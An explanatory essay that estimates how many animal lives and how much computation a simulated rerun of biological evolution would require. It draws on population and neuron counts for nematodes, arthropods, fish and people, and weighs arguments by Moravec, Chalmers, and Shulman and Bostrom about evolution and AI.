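# How many lives and how much computation would it take to rerun biological evolution?

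## What does it mean to rerun evolution?

A rerun of evolution is a computer simulation that repeats all or part of the evolution of life on Earth. The computer holds a population of simulated organisms, makes slightly altered copies of them, tests the copies and keeps those that do best. Life has existed on Earth for more than three and a half billion years. Animals with nervous systems have existed for less than one billion, and in that time wormlike creatures with very simple nervous systems gave rise to crows, octopuses and people. Nobody has simulated anything close to the whole of animal evolution, and it is not obvious how big a simulation that would take.

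Some writers ask whether a computer could repeat evolution and arrive at human-level intelligence, so they need to know how much computation that would take. This line of thought goes back at least to Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). Others worry that simulated animals might suffer as real ones do, so they need to know how many lives a rerun would involve.

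### Variation, selection and the test

Evolution by natural selection requires offspring that differ from their parents in heritable ways, and an environment in which some variants leave more descendants than others. A programmer can set up both on a computer, for example to find a program that steers a small simulated animal through a maze. She starts with a thousand programs, each a list of random numbers that determines how the animal reacts to what it senses. Nearly all of them steer the animal into a wall, but she keeps the hundred that get it furthest, makes ten copies of each, changes a few numbers in every copy, and tests the new thousand in the maze. After enough rounds, some programs may reach the exit, even though she never worked out how to solve the maze herself. Programmers call this a genetic or evolutionary algorithm. The test that determines which variants reproduce is the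 fitness function, which here is the distance travelled.

In nature, whether an animal reproduces depends on the food, predators, parasites and rivals around it, and the traits that help it reproduce change as these do. A simulation can also work without an explicit fitness function, if the programmer builds a world with food and rivals and lets survival there determine which organisms reproduce.

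Making a variant takes very little computation, because it only means changing a few numbers. Testing usually takes the most, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* If the aim is intelligence, a fair test plausibly has to simulate each candidate's brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest counting the nerve cells that evolution had to work with, and not just the organisms. Bacteria far outnumber animals but have no brains to simulate.

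### Three projects under one name

People who talk about simulating evolution can have projects of very different sizes in mind.

In a full replay of animal evolution, the computer simulates as many animals as ever lived, with nervous systems as large as theirs, for as long as they lived. The same individuals would not come back, because mutation and accident could change the outcome. In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam studied the role of chance on a small scale by running an artificial evolutionary system 19 times, changing only the seed (the starting value for the computer's random numbers), and tracking each run with twelve measures.

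A lineage replay follows only the ancestors of one species, such as the line from early worms to humans, and the surroundings that shaped them. The ancestors are a small fraction of all animals, but it is much harder to decide how much of their surroundings to include, because they lived among predators, prey and parasites that were also evolving. The size of the project depends on how many of these neighbours the programmer simulates in full and how many she replaces with something simpler, such as a predator that follows a fixed rule. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a sceptic who insists that the virtual world closely resemble the one in which our ancestors evolved. They think this demand becomes utterly infeasible if it extends to accuracy at the level of microscopic physics.

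The third kind of project, breeding on tests, leaves out the historical animals. Programs prove theorems or play simple games, and the programmer designs the tasks to reward the abilities she wants. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) describes something like this when it lists "artificial evolution", in which a population of AI systems changes through variation and selection, among the possible routes to AI. Shulman and Bostrom expect an engineer to do better with an artificial environment than with a copy of nature. The size of this kind of project is the hardest to estimate, because a full replay has a historical quantity to match, but the historical record doesn't show how many programs a well-designed test would have to evaluate.

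### Neurons, FLOP and powers of ten

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. To simulate a network of neurons, a computer repeatedly calculates the signals arriving at each neuron through its synapses and the neuron's response. Each arithmetic step in these calculations, such as a multiplication or addition, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

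FLOP measures an amount of calculation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures its speed. A computer running at 10^9 FLOP/s performs about 9 × 10^13 FLOP in a day. Some sources, including Shulman and Bostrom, write FLOP/s as FLOPS, which is easy to misread as a plural.

The numbers in this subject are so large, and most of them so uncertain, that writers give them as powers of ten. 10^3 is a thousand, 10^6 is a million, and multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^31 and 10^34 differ by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. At this scale a 30 per cent error in an input hardly matters, but an error of a factor of a thousand throws the answer off by the same factor, because the formulas only multiply and divide.

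### Two formulas

The standing population is the number of individuals alive at one moment. An organism-life is one individual's existence from start to death, counted once whatever its length. With those terms, the arithmetic is short:

Lives = standing population × duration ÷ average lifespan

Operations = standing population × operations per second per animal × duration

Take a toy case. A simulation keeps 1,000 animals alive at all times for 1,000 days, and each animal lives 10 days. The run then contains a million animal-days. Each life uses up ten of them, which makes 100,000 lives. (Equivalently, the whole population replaces itself every ten days, a hundred times over.)

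We can estimate the operations by assuming that each animal has 1,000 neurons, which Moravec thought adequate for slow creatures such as slugs and worms, and that each neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s, the figure Shulman and Bostrom give for an extremely simple neuron model. One animal then takes 10^6 FLOP/s, and the thousand together take 10^9 FLOP/s. Over a thousand days, or 8.64 × 10^7 seconds, the total is roughly 10^17 FLOP. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1,200,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Using it raises the total to about 10^20 FLOP, while the number of lives stays at 100,000.

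Lifespan affects the number of lives but not the computation. If nine newborns in ten die after a single day and only the tenth lives the full ten days, the average lifespan falls to 1.9 days, and the same run contains about 526,000 lives. The FLOP total stays the same because the computer still simulates 1,000 animals at a time. Standing population and duration affect both totals, while the detail of the brain affects only the computation. An author who misjudges how many of the young die can therefore be roughly right about the computation and badly wrong about the number of lives.

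Both formulas treat the population as constant and every animal as average. Real populations grow and shrink, and they include animals as different as slugs and elephants, so a careful estimate either uses averages over the whole period or does the sum separately for each group and era. Either way, the unit is the animal-second, one animal alive for one second. The best-known total, researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of about 10^41 FLOP for all animal nervous systems, is based on the operations formula, with Earth's numbers in place of the toy ones.

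### Can engineers do what evolution did?

Moravec wrote that if we find something that evolved naturally, we can be sure that designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. This argument does not depend on rerunning evolution. As an analogy, he pointed out that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

Finding the best arrangement of many parts by searching all at once takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Twenty parts with ten options each require 10^20 trials. Building the same device in four stages of five parts, with each stage settled before the next begins, takes 4 × 10^5. The result will probably be clumsier than the best possible design, but it can be built. Moravec thought evolution had worked in stages like this, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. He thought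 it faced the same limits as engineers, so a thing too hard for human technology should not turn up in biology either.

He also held that the machines of his day were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an early reply in the computer files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objects that the ideas then current in the field might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suggests that existing computers might be enough if programmed well. If a rerun of evolution worked, it would need no theory of intelligence, only a suitable test and an enormous amount of computing power. Much of the dispute would then be about how much power it needed.

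Chalmers states the evolutionary argument as two premises and a conclusion. Evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution produced it, then we can produce AI within centuries. So there will be AI, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without foresight, and that people, who have foresight, should be able to go much faster. He lists possible objections, such as that evolution needed a history too complex to duplicate or an enormous amount of luck. In response, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes the second easier to accept and moves the disagreement to the first. Unlike Moravec, he thinks that the main obstacle is software and that hardware trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive.

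Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treat evolution's achievement as an upper bound on difficulty. Evolution had huge populations and many generations but could only explore nearby improvements by random mutation. People have less time and fewer resources, but they can plan and theorise. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were hard for evolution and comparatively easy for us.

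Shulman and Bostrom saw that claims of this sort conflate two arguments. One, the argument from problem difficulty, is that if blind evolution could find intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This requires optimism about engineers, and the evidence for that optimism must come from outside evolution. With enough such evidence, they note, the appeal to evolution becomes redundant, because one would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could not.

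The argument from evolutionary algorithms concerns a rerun in the proper sense. Its premises, in paraphrase, are these:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run genetic algorithms that apply, within a human timescale, as much cumulative optimisation power as natural selection applied in our past.

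These premises imply that engineers will soon be able to run genetic algorithms that achieve results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise. In the second, "non-hard" means roughly that small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life also develop intelligence. If Earth was lucky, a rerun might have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one, and the computation required would grow in proportion.

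The numerical estimates apply to the third premise, but imperfectly. The premise concerns optimisation power, the amount of effective searching that selection did, while the estimates count the operations of nervous systems. The two match only if testing a variant means running its brain for a whole natural life. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a good test could evaluate an organism with far fewer operations.

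### Why count the lives?

Writers on suffering care most about how many animals a rerun of evolution would involve. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, suggest that a superintelligent AI might simulate the history of life on Earth to gain scientific information, or to locate the "Great Filter", meaning whatever stops intelligent civilisations from becoming common in the universe. Such a simulation could repeat the suffering of wild animals. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, imagines vast numbers of simulations of evolution on different kinds of planets, run to learn what sorts of extraterrestrials exist and how common they are. He adds that most wild animals die painfully shortly after birth. The lives formula gives its largest answers when most animals die that young.

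None of this matters morally unless simulated animals can feel something. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) puts the probability that large simulations containing conscious minds of any kind will become feasible at about 60 per cent, provided technological progress does not halt in the next century.

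## How many animals are alive at once, and how many neurons do they have?

Both formulas start from a standing population, the number of animals alive at once. Ecologists estimate it by counting the animals in small samples of soil, mud or water and scaling up to the whole planet.

Two compilations collect the results for all the major groups. Tomasik keeps one on his website, Reducing Suffering, and describes its figures as amateur estimates. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is a census of the carbon in each group's living bodies, with an added table of numbers of individuals, rounded to the nearest power of ten. Where both compilations cover the same kind of animal, the census figure falls within Tomasik's range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both took their numbers of livestock, birds and land arthropods from the same older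 sources.

Researchers have since counted soil nematodes and land arthropods much more thoroughly. Soil nematodes are roundworms, mostly too small to see without a microscope. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, put the number of soil nematodes at 4.4 × 10^20, a figure from a study published in 2019. Land arthropods are animals with jointed legs and hard outer skeletons, such as insects, spiders and mites. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimated that there are about 10^19 of them.

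| Animals | Alive at one moment | Method and source | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | Soil samples, extended to all land by a statistical model (Van den Hoogen and colleagues) | ± 0.6 × 10^20 as published |
| Seabed nematodes | 10^20 | 128 studies, scaled up by water depth (Ray, quoted on Reducing Suffering) | 10^20 to 10^21 |
| Land arthropods | 10^19 | About 7,000 measurements, scaled up by biome (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 0.5 to 2 × 10^19 |
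| Land insects only | under 5 × 10^17 | The remainder after mites and springtails (Rosenberg and colleagues) | an upper limit |
| Copepods and other marine arthropods | 10^20 | Literature survey (Bar-On and colleagues) | 10^18 to 10^21 |
| Fish | 10^15 | Literature survey (Bar-On and colleagues) | 10^13 to 10^15 or more |
| Wild birds | 10^11 | Densities multiplied by area (Reducing Suffering) | 2 × 10^9 to 4 × 10^11 |
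| Wild mammals | 10^11 | British densities, extended to the world (Reducing Suffering) | 2.5 × 10^10 to 10^12 |
| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | National censuses | a few per cent |

### From soil samples to a global total

*A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the data behind the nematode count. A researcher digs up soil from the top 15 centimetres, separates out the worms and counts them per 100 grams of dry soil. The separation is most often done with a Baermann funnel, in which the worms wriggle out of damp soil into water and sink. The team collected 6,825 such samples, 66 more than the 2019 study had, and averaged those from the same square kilometre, which left 1,933 squares. For each square they looked up 73 facts about its soil, climate, vegetation and human use. The 2019 study fitted a statistical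 model to data of this kind and used it to predict the number of worms everywhere else on land, which has about 210 million squares.

A rough hand calculation gives a range that includes the published total. The samples average about 2,700 worms per 100 grams of soil, with a median of about 860. If a cubic metre of soil weighs 1.3 tonnes, the top 15 centimetres of a square metre weigh 195 kilograms and hold about 5 million worms at the mean density, or 1.7 million at the median. Over 134 million square kilometres of land, that makes 7 × 10^20 worms at the mean, or 2 × 10^20 at the median.

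The gap between the mean and the median shows how much a few very dense samples raise the mean. The sub-Arctic holds 38 per cent of the estimated total, but only 148 of the samples came from tundra and 669 from northern conifer forest. The far north of Canada and Russia is also among the regions whose conditions the samples represent worst. Extraction methods differ in how many worms they recover, and the count leaves out worms deeper than 15 centimetres. The published error of about 15 per cent therefore understates the uncertainty.

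*Chitin estimation in agricultural soils* treats the 2019 estimate of the weight of nematodes as too low, and prefers an older survey that found 10^6 to 10^7 nematodes per square metre, each weighing 1 to 10 micrograms. The 2019 count of 4.4 × 10^20 worms, spread over all land, comes to about 3.3 million per square metre, which is well inside that range. The disagreement is mostly about how much a worm weighs, which doesn't affect a count of animals or neurons.

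Rosenberg and colleagues used a simpler method for arthropods. They sorted measurements from about 500 sites by biome (a type of region, such as desert or tropical forest) and multiplied each biome's average density by its area. Northern conifer forest has about 200,000 soil arthropods per square metre and desert about 1,000. To estimate the sampling error in the averages, they recalculated them many times from random redraws of the sites. They then added up the biomes' lower limits, and separately their upper limits, as if every estimate had erred in the same direction. This widened the range by up to a factor of four.

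They still call the result tentative. Ecologists tend to sample in rich countries and in seasons when arthropods are plentiful. Dividing the biomes differently changed the estimated weight of soil arthropods by only about 10 per cent, but this check reuses the same measurements, so it can't reveal an error they all share.

Errors shared across samples can be large. An early estimate of 3 × 10^30 microbes in the sediment under the seafloor was extrapolated from samples that did not represent the less productive parts of the ocean. When later researchers sampled more widely, the figure fell to about 3 × 10^29, as Bar-On and colleagues recount in the appendix to their census.

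### Most land arthropods are not insects

Mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects) make up more than 95 per cent of the arthropods in soil. The rest number fewer than 5 × 10^17, including about 5 × 10^16 ants. Arthropods living above ground add little. Their total dry weight is about 50 million tonnes, which would be only 6 × 10^16 animals if each weighed as much as the average soil ant.

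An earlier team separately estimated that there are 1 to 6 × 10^16 ants by scaling up from more than 26,800 square metres of leaf litter. This range overlaps with Rosenberg and colleagues' 1 to 9 × 10^16. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, regard the leaf-litter count as a great improvement on previous estimates.

Shulman and Bostrom use a figure of 10^19 insects, taken from a 1952 source. Tomasik suspects that the figures of 10^18 and 10^19 in use today come from the entomologist C. B. Williams, who in 1960 scaled up counts from one research station in south-east England. The station's count had risen from 20 million to between 200 and 400 million insects per acre as its technique improved. Williams applied the later count to all land and got about 8 × 10^18, but thought this might be too high because so much land is cold, and settled on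 10^18 as a working figure. Tomasik argues that Williams's "insects" probably included mites and springtails. So 10^19 is a good estimate for land arthropods, but at least twenty times too high for insects.

### The sea

Ray's seabed figure of 9 × 10^19 small animals, mostly nematodes, is equivalent to about 250,000 per square metre of ocean floor. Local samples usually show higher densities. *An approach for the identification of exemplar sites* reports averages of 550,000 to over 800,000 small sediment animals per square metre at four sites, about 86 per cent of them nematodes. *Different Oceanographic Regimes in the Vicinity of the Antarctic Peninsula* reports 2.75 to 5.5 million nematodes per square metre near the peninsula. *Variation in Meiofaunal Abundance and Composition Across an Estuarine Bay* mentions a British estuary with 22 million per square metre.

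Estuaries cover very little of the seabed, and biologists seldom choose to sample mud with few animals, so the sampled densities may be higher than average. Even if the lowest Antarctic density held everywhere, the seabed would have 10^21 nematodes, more than twice as many as the soil. Data are thinnest for the deep sea, which makes up about 91 per cent of the ocean floor. According to *Cosmopolitanism and Biogeography of the Genus Manganonema*, the source of that figure, studies of nematode diversity in the deep sea had covered a combined area of 60 to 70 square metres.

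Copepods are small crustaceans, most of them a millimetre or two long, that drift in open water. Tomasik quotes a source that puts their number at 10^18. The census estimates 10^20 marine arthropods of all kinds, containing about a billion tonnes of carbon. If there were only 10^18, each would contain a milligram of carbon on average, more than twice as much as an ant. That seems far too heavy for a group made up mostly of copepods, so 10^20 is the better figure unless the carbon estimate is badly wrong. One copepod in every litre of seawater would make about 1.3 × 10^21, but Tomasik doubts that the deepest water has that many per litre.

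Estimates of fish biomass have also changed a lot. An older compilation put it below 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon, and the census puts it at 0.7 billion. Tomasik found a claim that bristlemouths alone, which are small deep-sea fish, number 10^14 to 10^15.

### Birds and mammals

Published bird counts run from about 87 billion breeding birds to 400 billion birds of all kinds. Tomasik's sources for mammals include a paper that multiplies bird numbers by 2.25, the ratio of mammals to birds in British surveys, and a guess that Britain has 285 million wild mammals, or about six per human adult. He quotes a critic, Venkateshan K, who objects that ecologists mostly study places where animals are common. Correcting for this, Venkateshan estimates about 25 billion wild mammals and fewer than 2 billion wild birds, though he doesn't want these numbers taken at face value either.

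The top of Tomasik's mammal range, 10^12, seems too high given the census. Wild land mammals contain about 3 million tonnes of carbon. Divided among 10^12 animals, that is 3 grams of carbon each, or a body weight of around 16 grams, so the average wild land mammal would have to weigh less than a mouse.

These disputes hardly matter for a rerun of evolution, because even the highest estimates put mammals and birds together at fewer than one in 100 million animals.

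### Neurons per animal

Researchers have counted every neuron in only a few species. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302, and the estimates below assume that other nematodes are similar. Shulman and Bostrom give about 10^5 neurons for a fruit fly, 250,000 for an ant, just under 10^6 for a honeybee and under 10^11 for a human. They think most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome (a map of neurons and their connections) of an adult fruit fly's brain. It contains about 139,000 neurons, which is fairly close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

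Mites are too numerous to ignore, but their size limits how many neurons they can have. Tomasik cites a measurement of a dust mite's brain at 30 to 40 micrometres across. At the density of neurons in a human brain, a sphere of that size would hold about one neuron, so mite neurons must be far smaller than ours. Even if cells 2 micrometres across filled the whole sphere, it would hold only about 5,000.

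The total number of neurons in land arthropods depends heavily on their average brain size. If 10^19 of them have 1,000 neurons each, the total is 10^22, and if each has as many as a fruit fly, it is 10^24. Shulman and Bostrom assumed fruit-fly brains for all of them to err on the high side, then multiplied by ten to allow for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gave 10^25 neurons in the world. Since nearly all land arthropods are mites and springtails, their total is much more likely to be near 10^22.

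The next table shows each population multiplied by neurons per animal. The figures for marine arthropods, fish, and wild birds and mammals are assumed round numbers, and the lower limit for mites and springtails is also a guess.

| Animals | Alive at one moment | Neurons each | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copepods and other marine arthropods | 10^20 | 10^3 to 10^4 (assumed) | 10^23 to 10^24 |
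| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | 302 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Seabed nematodes | 10^20 to 10^21 | 302 | 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 1 to 5 × 10^22 |
| Ants | 5 × 10^16 | 250,000 | 10^22 |
| Other land insects | under 5 × 10^17 | 3,000 to 10^5 | 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 10^7 (assumed) | 10^22 |
| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | just under 10^11 | 8 × 10^20 |
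| Wild birds and mammals | 2 × 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^8 (assumed) | 2 × 10^19 to 10^20 |

The rows add up to between 3 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 neurons, roughly a thirtieth to a sixth of Shulman and Bostrom's total. Nematodes are by far the most numerous animals, and 10^21 of them would have about 3 × 10^23 neurons. But marine arthropods together have more neurons than nematodes if the average copepod has more than a few thousand. The sum therefore depends mostly on how many copepods there are and how many neurons each has, and the sources here give only weak evidence for either number.

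Some less numerous groups also rank higher by total neurons than by population because they have larger brains. Only about one land arthropod in 200 is an ant, but ants have as many neurons as all mites and springtails combined, if each mite and springtail has 1,000. Humans are about one animal in 10^11 but have roughly a thousandth of the world's neurons, probably more than all wild birds and mammals combined. The human share was much smaller before agriculture, when Shulman and Bostrom estimate there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

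### The distant past

All these figures are for the present, but a total over evolutionary history requires an average across hundreds of millions of years. Fossils can show that a kind of animal existed but rarely how many lived in a square metre, and soft worms less than a millimetre long hardly ever leave fossils.

*Variations in climate habitability parameters and their effect on Earth's biosphere* uses oxygen, temperature, carbon dioxide and runoff from land to estimate how the total mass of life changed over the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years. In its estimates, more oxygen generally went with more life, but the correlations are not clear-cut. The total mass of life is a poor guide to animals, because plants account for about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things today, and animals for only about 2 billion.

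Some of today's largest populations could not have existed 500 million years ago, when plants had barely begun to spread over the land and there was little soil for nematodes, mites or insects to live in. The oldest known ant fossils are only about 100 million years old. Removing every land animal from the table removes between a sixth and a half of the neurons, which is a small change for estimates this uncertain. Marine animals are a larger source of uncertainty, because these sources don't show whether the oceans then held as many small animals as today's, a tenth as many or a hundredth as many.

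Animal populations can also change quickly. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals had about seven times as much biomass before the extinctions of large mammals that began around 50,000 years ago. Mammals have too few neurons for this to affect the total neuron count, but if marine arthropod populations changed as much, an estimate that assumes today's population held for 500 million years could be several times too high or too low.

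## How many organisms have ever lived?

The number of organisms that have ever lived depends on how many were alive at a time, how long the population lasted, and how quickly new organisms replaced old ones. Published totals range from about 10^27 to 10^40, and much of that spread comes from differences in what was counted. The highest totals are for cells, nearly all of them microbes, and the lowest are for animals.

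### All the cells there have ever been

Crockford, an earth scientist at Carleton University, and his colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have existed on Earth. They based this on primary production, the process by which plants, algae and some bacteria turn carbon from carbon dioxide and similar compounds into living matter. Today it takes up about 200 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Geologists infer past rates from evidence in old rocks, such as the isotopes of oxygen (atoms of slightly different weights) in sulfate from ancient salt deposits. The team compiled existing estimates of these rates, which gave a total of about 10^20 tonnes of carbon since life began, and then used today's ratio of production to cells to convert that total into a number of cells.

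At today's rate, 10^20 tonnes would take only 500 million years to produce, so production must have been much lower for most of the planet's history. Earth now has about 10^30 cells. For the total to reach 10^39, they would have to be replaced a billion times in those 500 million years, or once every six months. For the total to reach 10^40, they would have to be replaced every 18 days. The tenfold range in published estimates therefore corresponds to a tenfold difference in how long the average cell lasts.

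The lifespans of real cells differ far more than that. McMahon and Parnell, in *The Deep History of Earth's Biomass*, attribute between a tenth and a third of the present mass of life to microbes deep underground, which replace themselves slowly. They argue that before about 400 million years ago, surface life had little mass but replaced itself quickly. Multiplying the number of cells alive today by the age of life and dividing by the lifespan of a surface microbe would greatly overcount the underground cells.

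An estimate based on production avoids part of this problem, but it assumes that a tonne of carbon supported as many cells in the past as it does now. That may be wrong, because land plants, which take up much of today's carbon, didn't exist for most of Earth's history. The number of cells alive today is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom use an older figure of 4 to 6 × 10^30, which would make the total about five times larger at the same rate of replacement. Much of the difference is probably due to seafloor microbes, whose estimated number later researchers cut by a factor of ten.

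The number of cells that have ever lived is also not quite the number of organisms. The estimate counts new cells rather than deaths, because a bacterium that divides in two stops existing as one individual without dying. It includes the cells in animal and plant bodies too, but Crockford considers these a secondary complication because microbes so heavily outnumber them.

### Baum's 10^35 creatures

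The physicist Eric Baum estimated how many creatures have ever lived in *What is Thought?* (2004). Shulman and Bostrom cite his estimate as 10^30 to 10^40. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the passage in which Baum uses the middle of that range, 10^35, and calls it a very rough estimate. Baum does not derive the number in that passage. He needed it for an argument about search, most of which would hold even if the number were far off.

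Baum treats DNA as a computer program written in 0s and 1s, and asks whether evolution could have found ours by trying every possible program in order of length. Each extra digit doubles the number of programs, so there are about 10^30 programs 100 digits long (the quoted passage has 10^33, about a thousand times too many). With 10^35 trials, evolution could have tried every program up to about 116 digits long, but Baum estimates that the program in human DNA has about 80 million digits. With 10^30 or 10^40 trials, the limit would be about 100 or 133 digits, so evolution could not have found our program this way at either end of the range.

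He then imagines a much better method, which finds the best program of *n* digits after *n*^4 trials. For 80 million digits that is 4 × 10^31 trials, which he rounds to 10^32. He writes that evolution "may have looked at this many". Here the estimated number of creatures does matter, because 10^35 would be more than enough and 10^30 would be about forty times too few.

The answer therefore depends on whether microbes count as trials. By the calculation below, about 10^30 animals have ever lived, which is the bottom of Baum's range. Crockford's count of cells reaches the top. One reason to include microbes is Baum's view that evolution spent billions of years improving how it searches, for example by producing genes that control the layout of whole body parts, so that later mutations could rearrange working parts instead of altering DNA at random. Someone who thinks engineers can skip everything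 before nervous systems would use the animal count instead.

### The figure of 4.5 × 10^27 animals

Science journalist Joanna Thompson estimates in Live Science's *How many animals have ever existed on Earth?* that about 4.5 × 10^27 animals have ever lived. She starts from a 2011 estimate that 7.7 million animal species are alive today, about half of them insects. A geoscientist told her that 99.9 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, so she multiplies by 100 to get 770 million species, of which 385 million are insects. She multiplies 385 million by the 10^19 insects alive today to get 3.85 × 10^27, then adds an allowance for other animals to reach her total.

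If 99.9 per cent of species are extinct, one in a thousand is alive today, so the multiplier should be 1,000, not 100. That correction alone would raise the answer to nearly 4 × 10^28 insects. The last multiplication makes a more serious mistake by giving each of the 385 million species a population of 10^19, the number of insects of all species alive today. It also omits lifespan and duration, so it doesn't account for one generation replacing another.

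The corrected calculation doesn't depend on the number of species. Suppose that 3.85 million insect species exist at any time, with 10^19 insects among them, or about 2.6 × 10^12 per species. If 385 million species have existed over 400 million years, the average species lasts 4 million years. With one generation a year, each species produces about 10^19 insects in total, and all the species together produce 4 × 10^27. If ten times as many species had existed over that period, each would have lasted a tenth as long, and the total would be the same.

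The shorter method is to multiply 10^19 insects by 400 million years at one generation a year, which also gives 4 × 10^27. Thompson's insect total matches this because her estimate of the number of past species, 385 million, happens to be close to the number of years insects have existed. If she had used the multiplier of 1,000, the totals would not have matched.

Even the corrected figure counts all land arthropods, not just insects. The soil surveys showed that most of the 10^19 are mites and springtails, and fewer than 5 × 10^17 are insects. At one generation a year, at most 2 × 10^26 insects have ever lived. Thompson's total also leaves out nematodes, the most numerous animals. Her list of living populations has mammals, birds, fish and insects, and the 0.65 × 10^27 she adds for everything else is far too small to include nematodes.

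### Nematodes and the total for animals

Soil and seabed together have roughly 10^21 nematodes. If the population had stayed that size for 10^16 seconds (about 320 million years), nematodes would have lived a total of 10^37 animal-seconds. Dividing this total by the average lifespan gives the number of lives. An average lifespan of three weeks (1.8 million seconds) gives about 5 × 10^30 nematodes, and four months (about 10 million seconds) gives about 10^30. Both lifespans are assumptions, chosen to represent a fast-living worm and a slow one.

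The next table repeats the calculation for other groups over the same 10^16 seconds. All the lifespans in it are assumptions too.

| Animals | Alive at one moment | Animal-seconds | Average life (assumed) | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 10^37 | 3 weeks to 4 months | 10^30 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Copepods and other marine arthropods | 10^20 | 10^36 | 1 month to 1 year | 3 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 |
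| Land arthropods | 10^19 | 10^35 | 1 month to 1 year | 3 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^28 |
| Land insects only | under 5 × 10^17 | under 5 × 10^33 | 1 month to 1 year | under 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 10^31 | 1 year | 3 × 10^23 |
| Wild birds and mammals | 2 × 10^11 to 10^12 | 2 × 10^27 to 10^28 | 1 year | 6 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 |

Nematodes make up most of the total, which is between 10^30 and about 6 × 10^30, or several hundred to over a thousand times Thompson's figure. Even so, for every animal that has lived there have been at least a hundred million cells, and perhaps ten billion.

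The choice of 10^16 seconds matters little. Using Thompson's date for the first animals, around 800 million years ago, would multiply every row by 2.5 and overcount the land animals. The assumption that populations were always as large as today's is much weaker. If ancient populations were smaller, every row would shrink in proportion.

### People

The most quoted estimate for humans is 117 billion, from Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, published by the Population Reference Bureau. They start with two people in 190,000 BCE, which they acknowledge is a simplification, and use rough population figures for a series of later dates. They assume constant growth between dates and multiply the population by a birth rate, which is 80 births a year per 1,000 people until 1 CE, about 60 for most of the next 1,650 years, and 17 by 2022.

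In a population of constant size, births equal deaths, so the annual birth rate is one divided by life expectancy. A rate of 80 births per 1,000 people per year therefore corresponds to a life expectancy of 12.5 years. The PRB article gives 10 to 12 years for Iron Age France and probably only about 10 years for most of human history.

Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a blog post, disputes this. It reports almost no documented population whose life expectancy stayed below 20 years for long. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 years. Assuming 24 years for farmers and 30 for hunter-gatherers lowers the total to 66 billion, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion.

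The lifespan explains most of the gap. Changing only PRB's birth rates before 1750, to the 42 per 1,000 that corresponds to a lifespan of 24 years, lowers the total from 117 billion to just under 80 billion, about three-quarters of the way to 66 billion. The rest of the gap comes from different population figures, some of them very weak. For the time before 10,000 BC, the blogger relied on Claude, an AI system, which "mostly guessed" the population of each continent. Those guesses have little effect on the total because so few people were alive then. They contribute about 3 billion births, and starting the count 300,000 years ago instead of 200,000 would add only about one billion more.

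PRB's table also contains an arithmetic error. It shows the population growing from 2 million to 5 million between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, at 80 births per 1,000, but lists only 1.1 billion births. Even a constant 2 million people would have had 6.7 billion children in that time, and steady growth gives about 11 billion. The entry for the earlier period is about 6 billion too high, so correcting both would raise the total by less than 4 billion.

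The method of averaging the population between dates matters more. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* compares two methods on the same data, an older PRB table that starts 50,000 years ago. One assumes a constant growth rate between dates and divides the total years lived by life expectancy, which gives about 93 billion people. The other, devised by a group of school pupils, uses the midpoint of the populations at the start and end of each period and gives more than 140 billion. The midpoint is too high because a population growing at a constant rate is below it for most of the period. Between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, PRB's population rises from 5 million to 300 million, so the midpoint is about 150 million, but the average under constant growth is only about 72 million.

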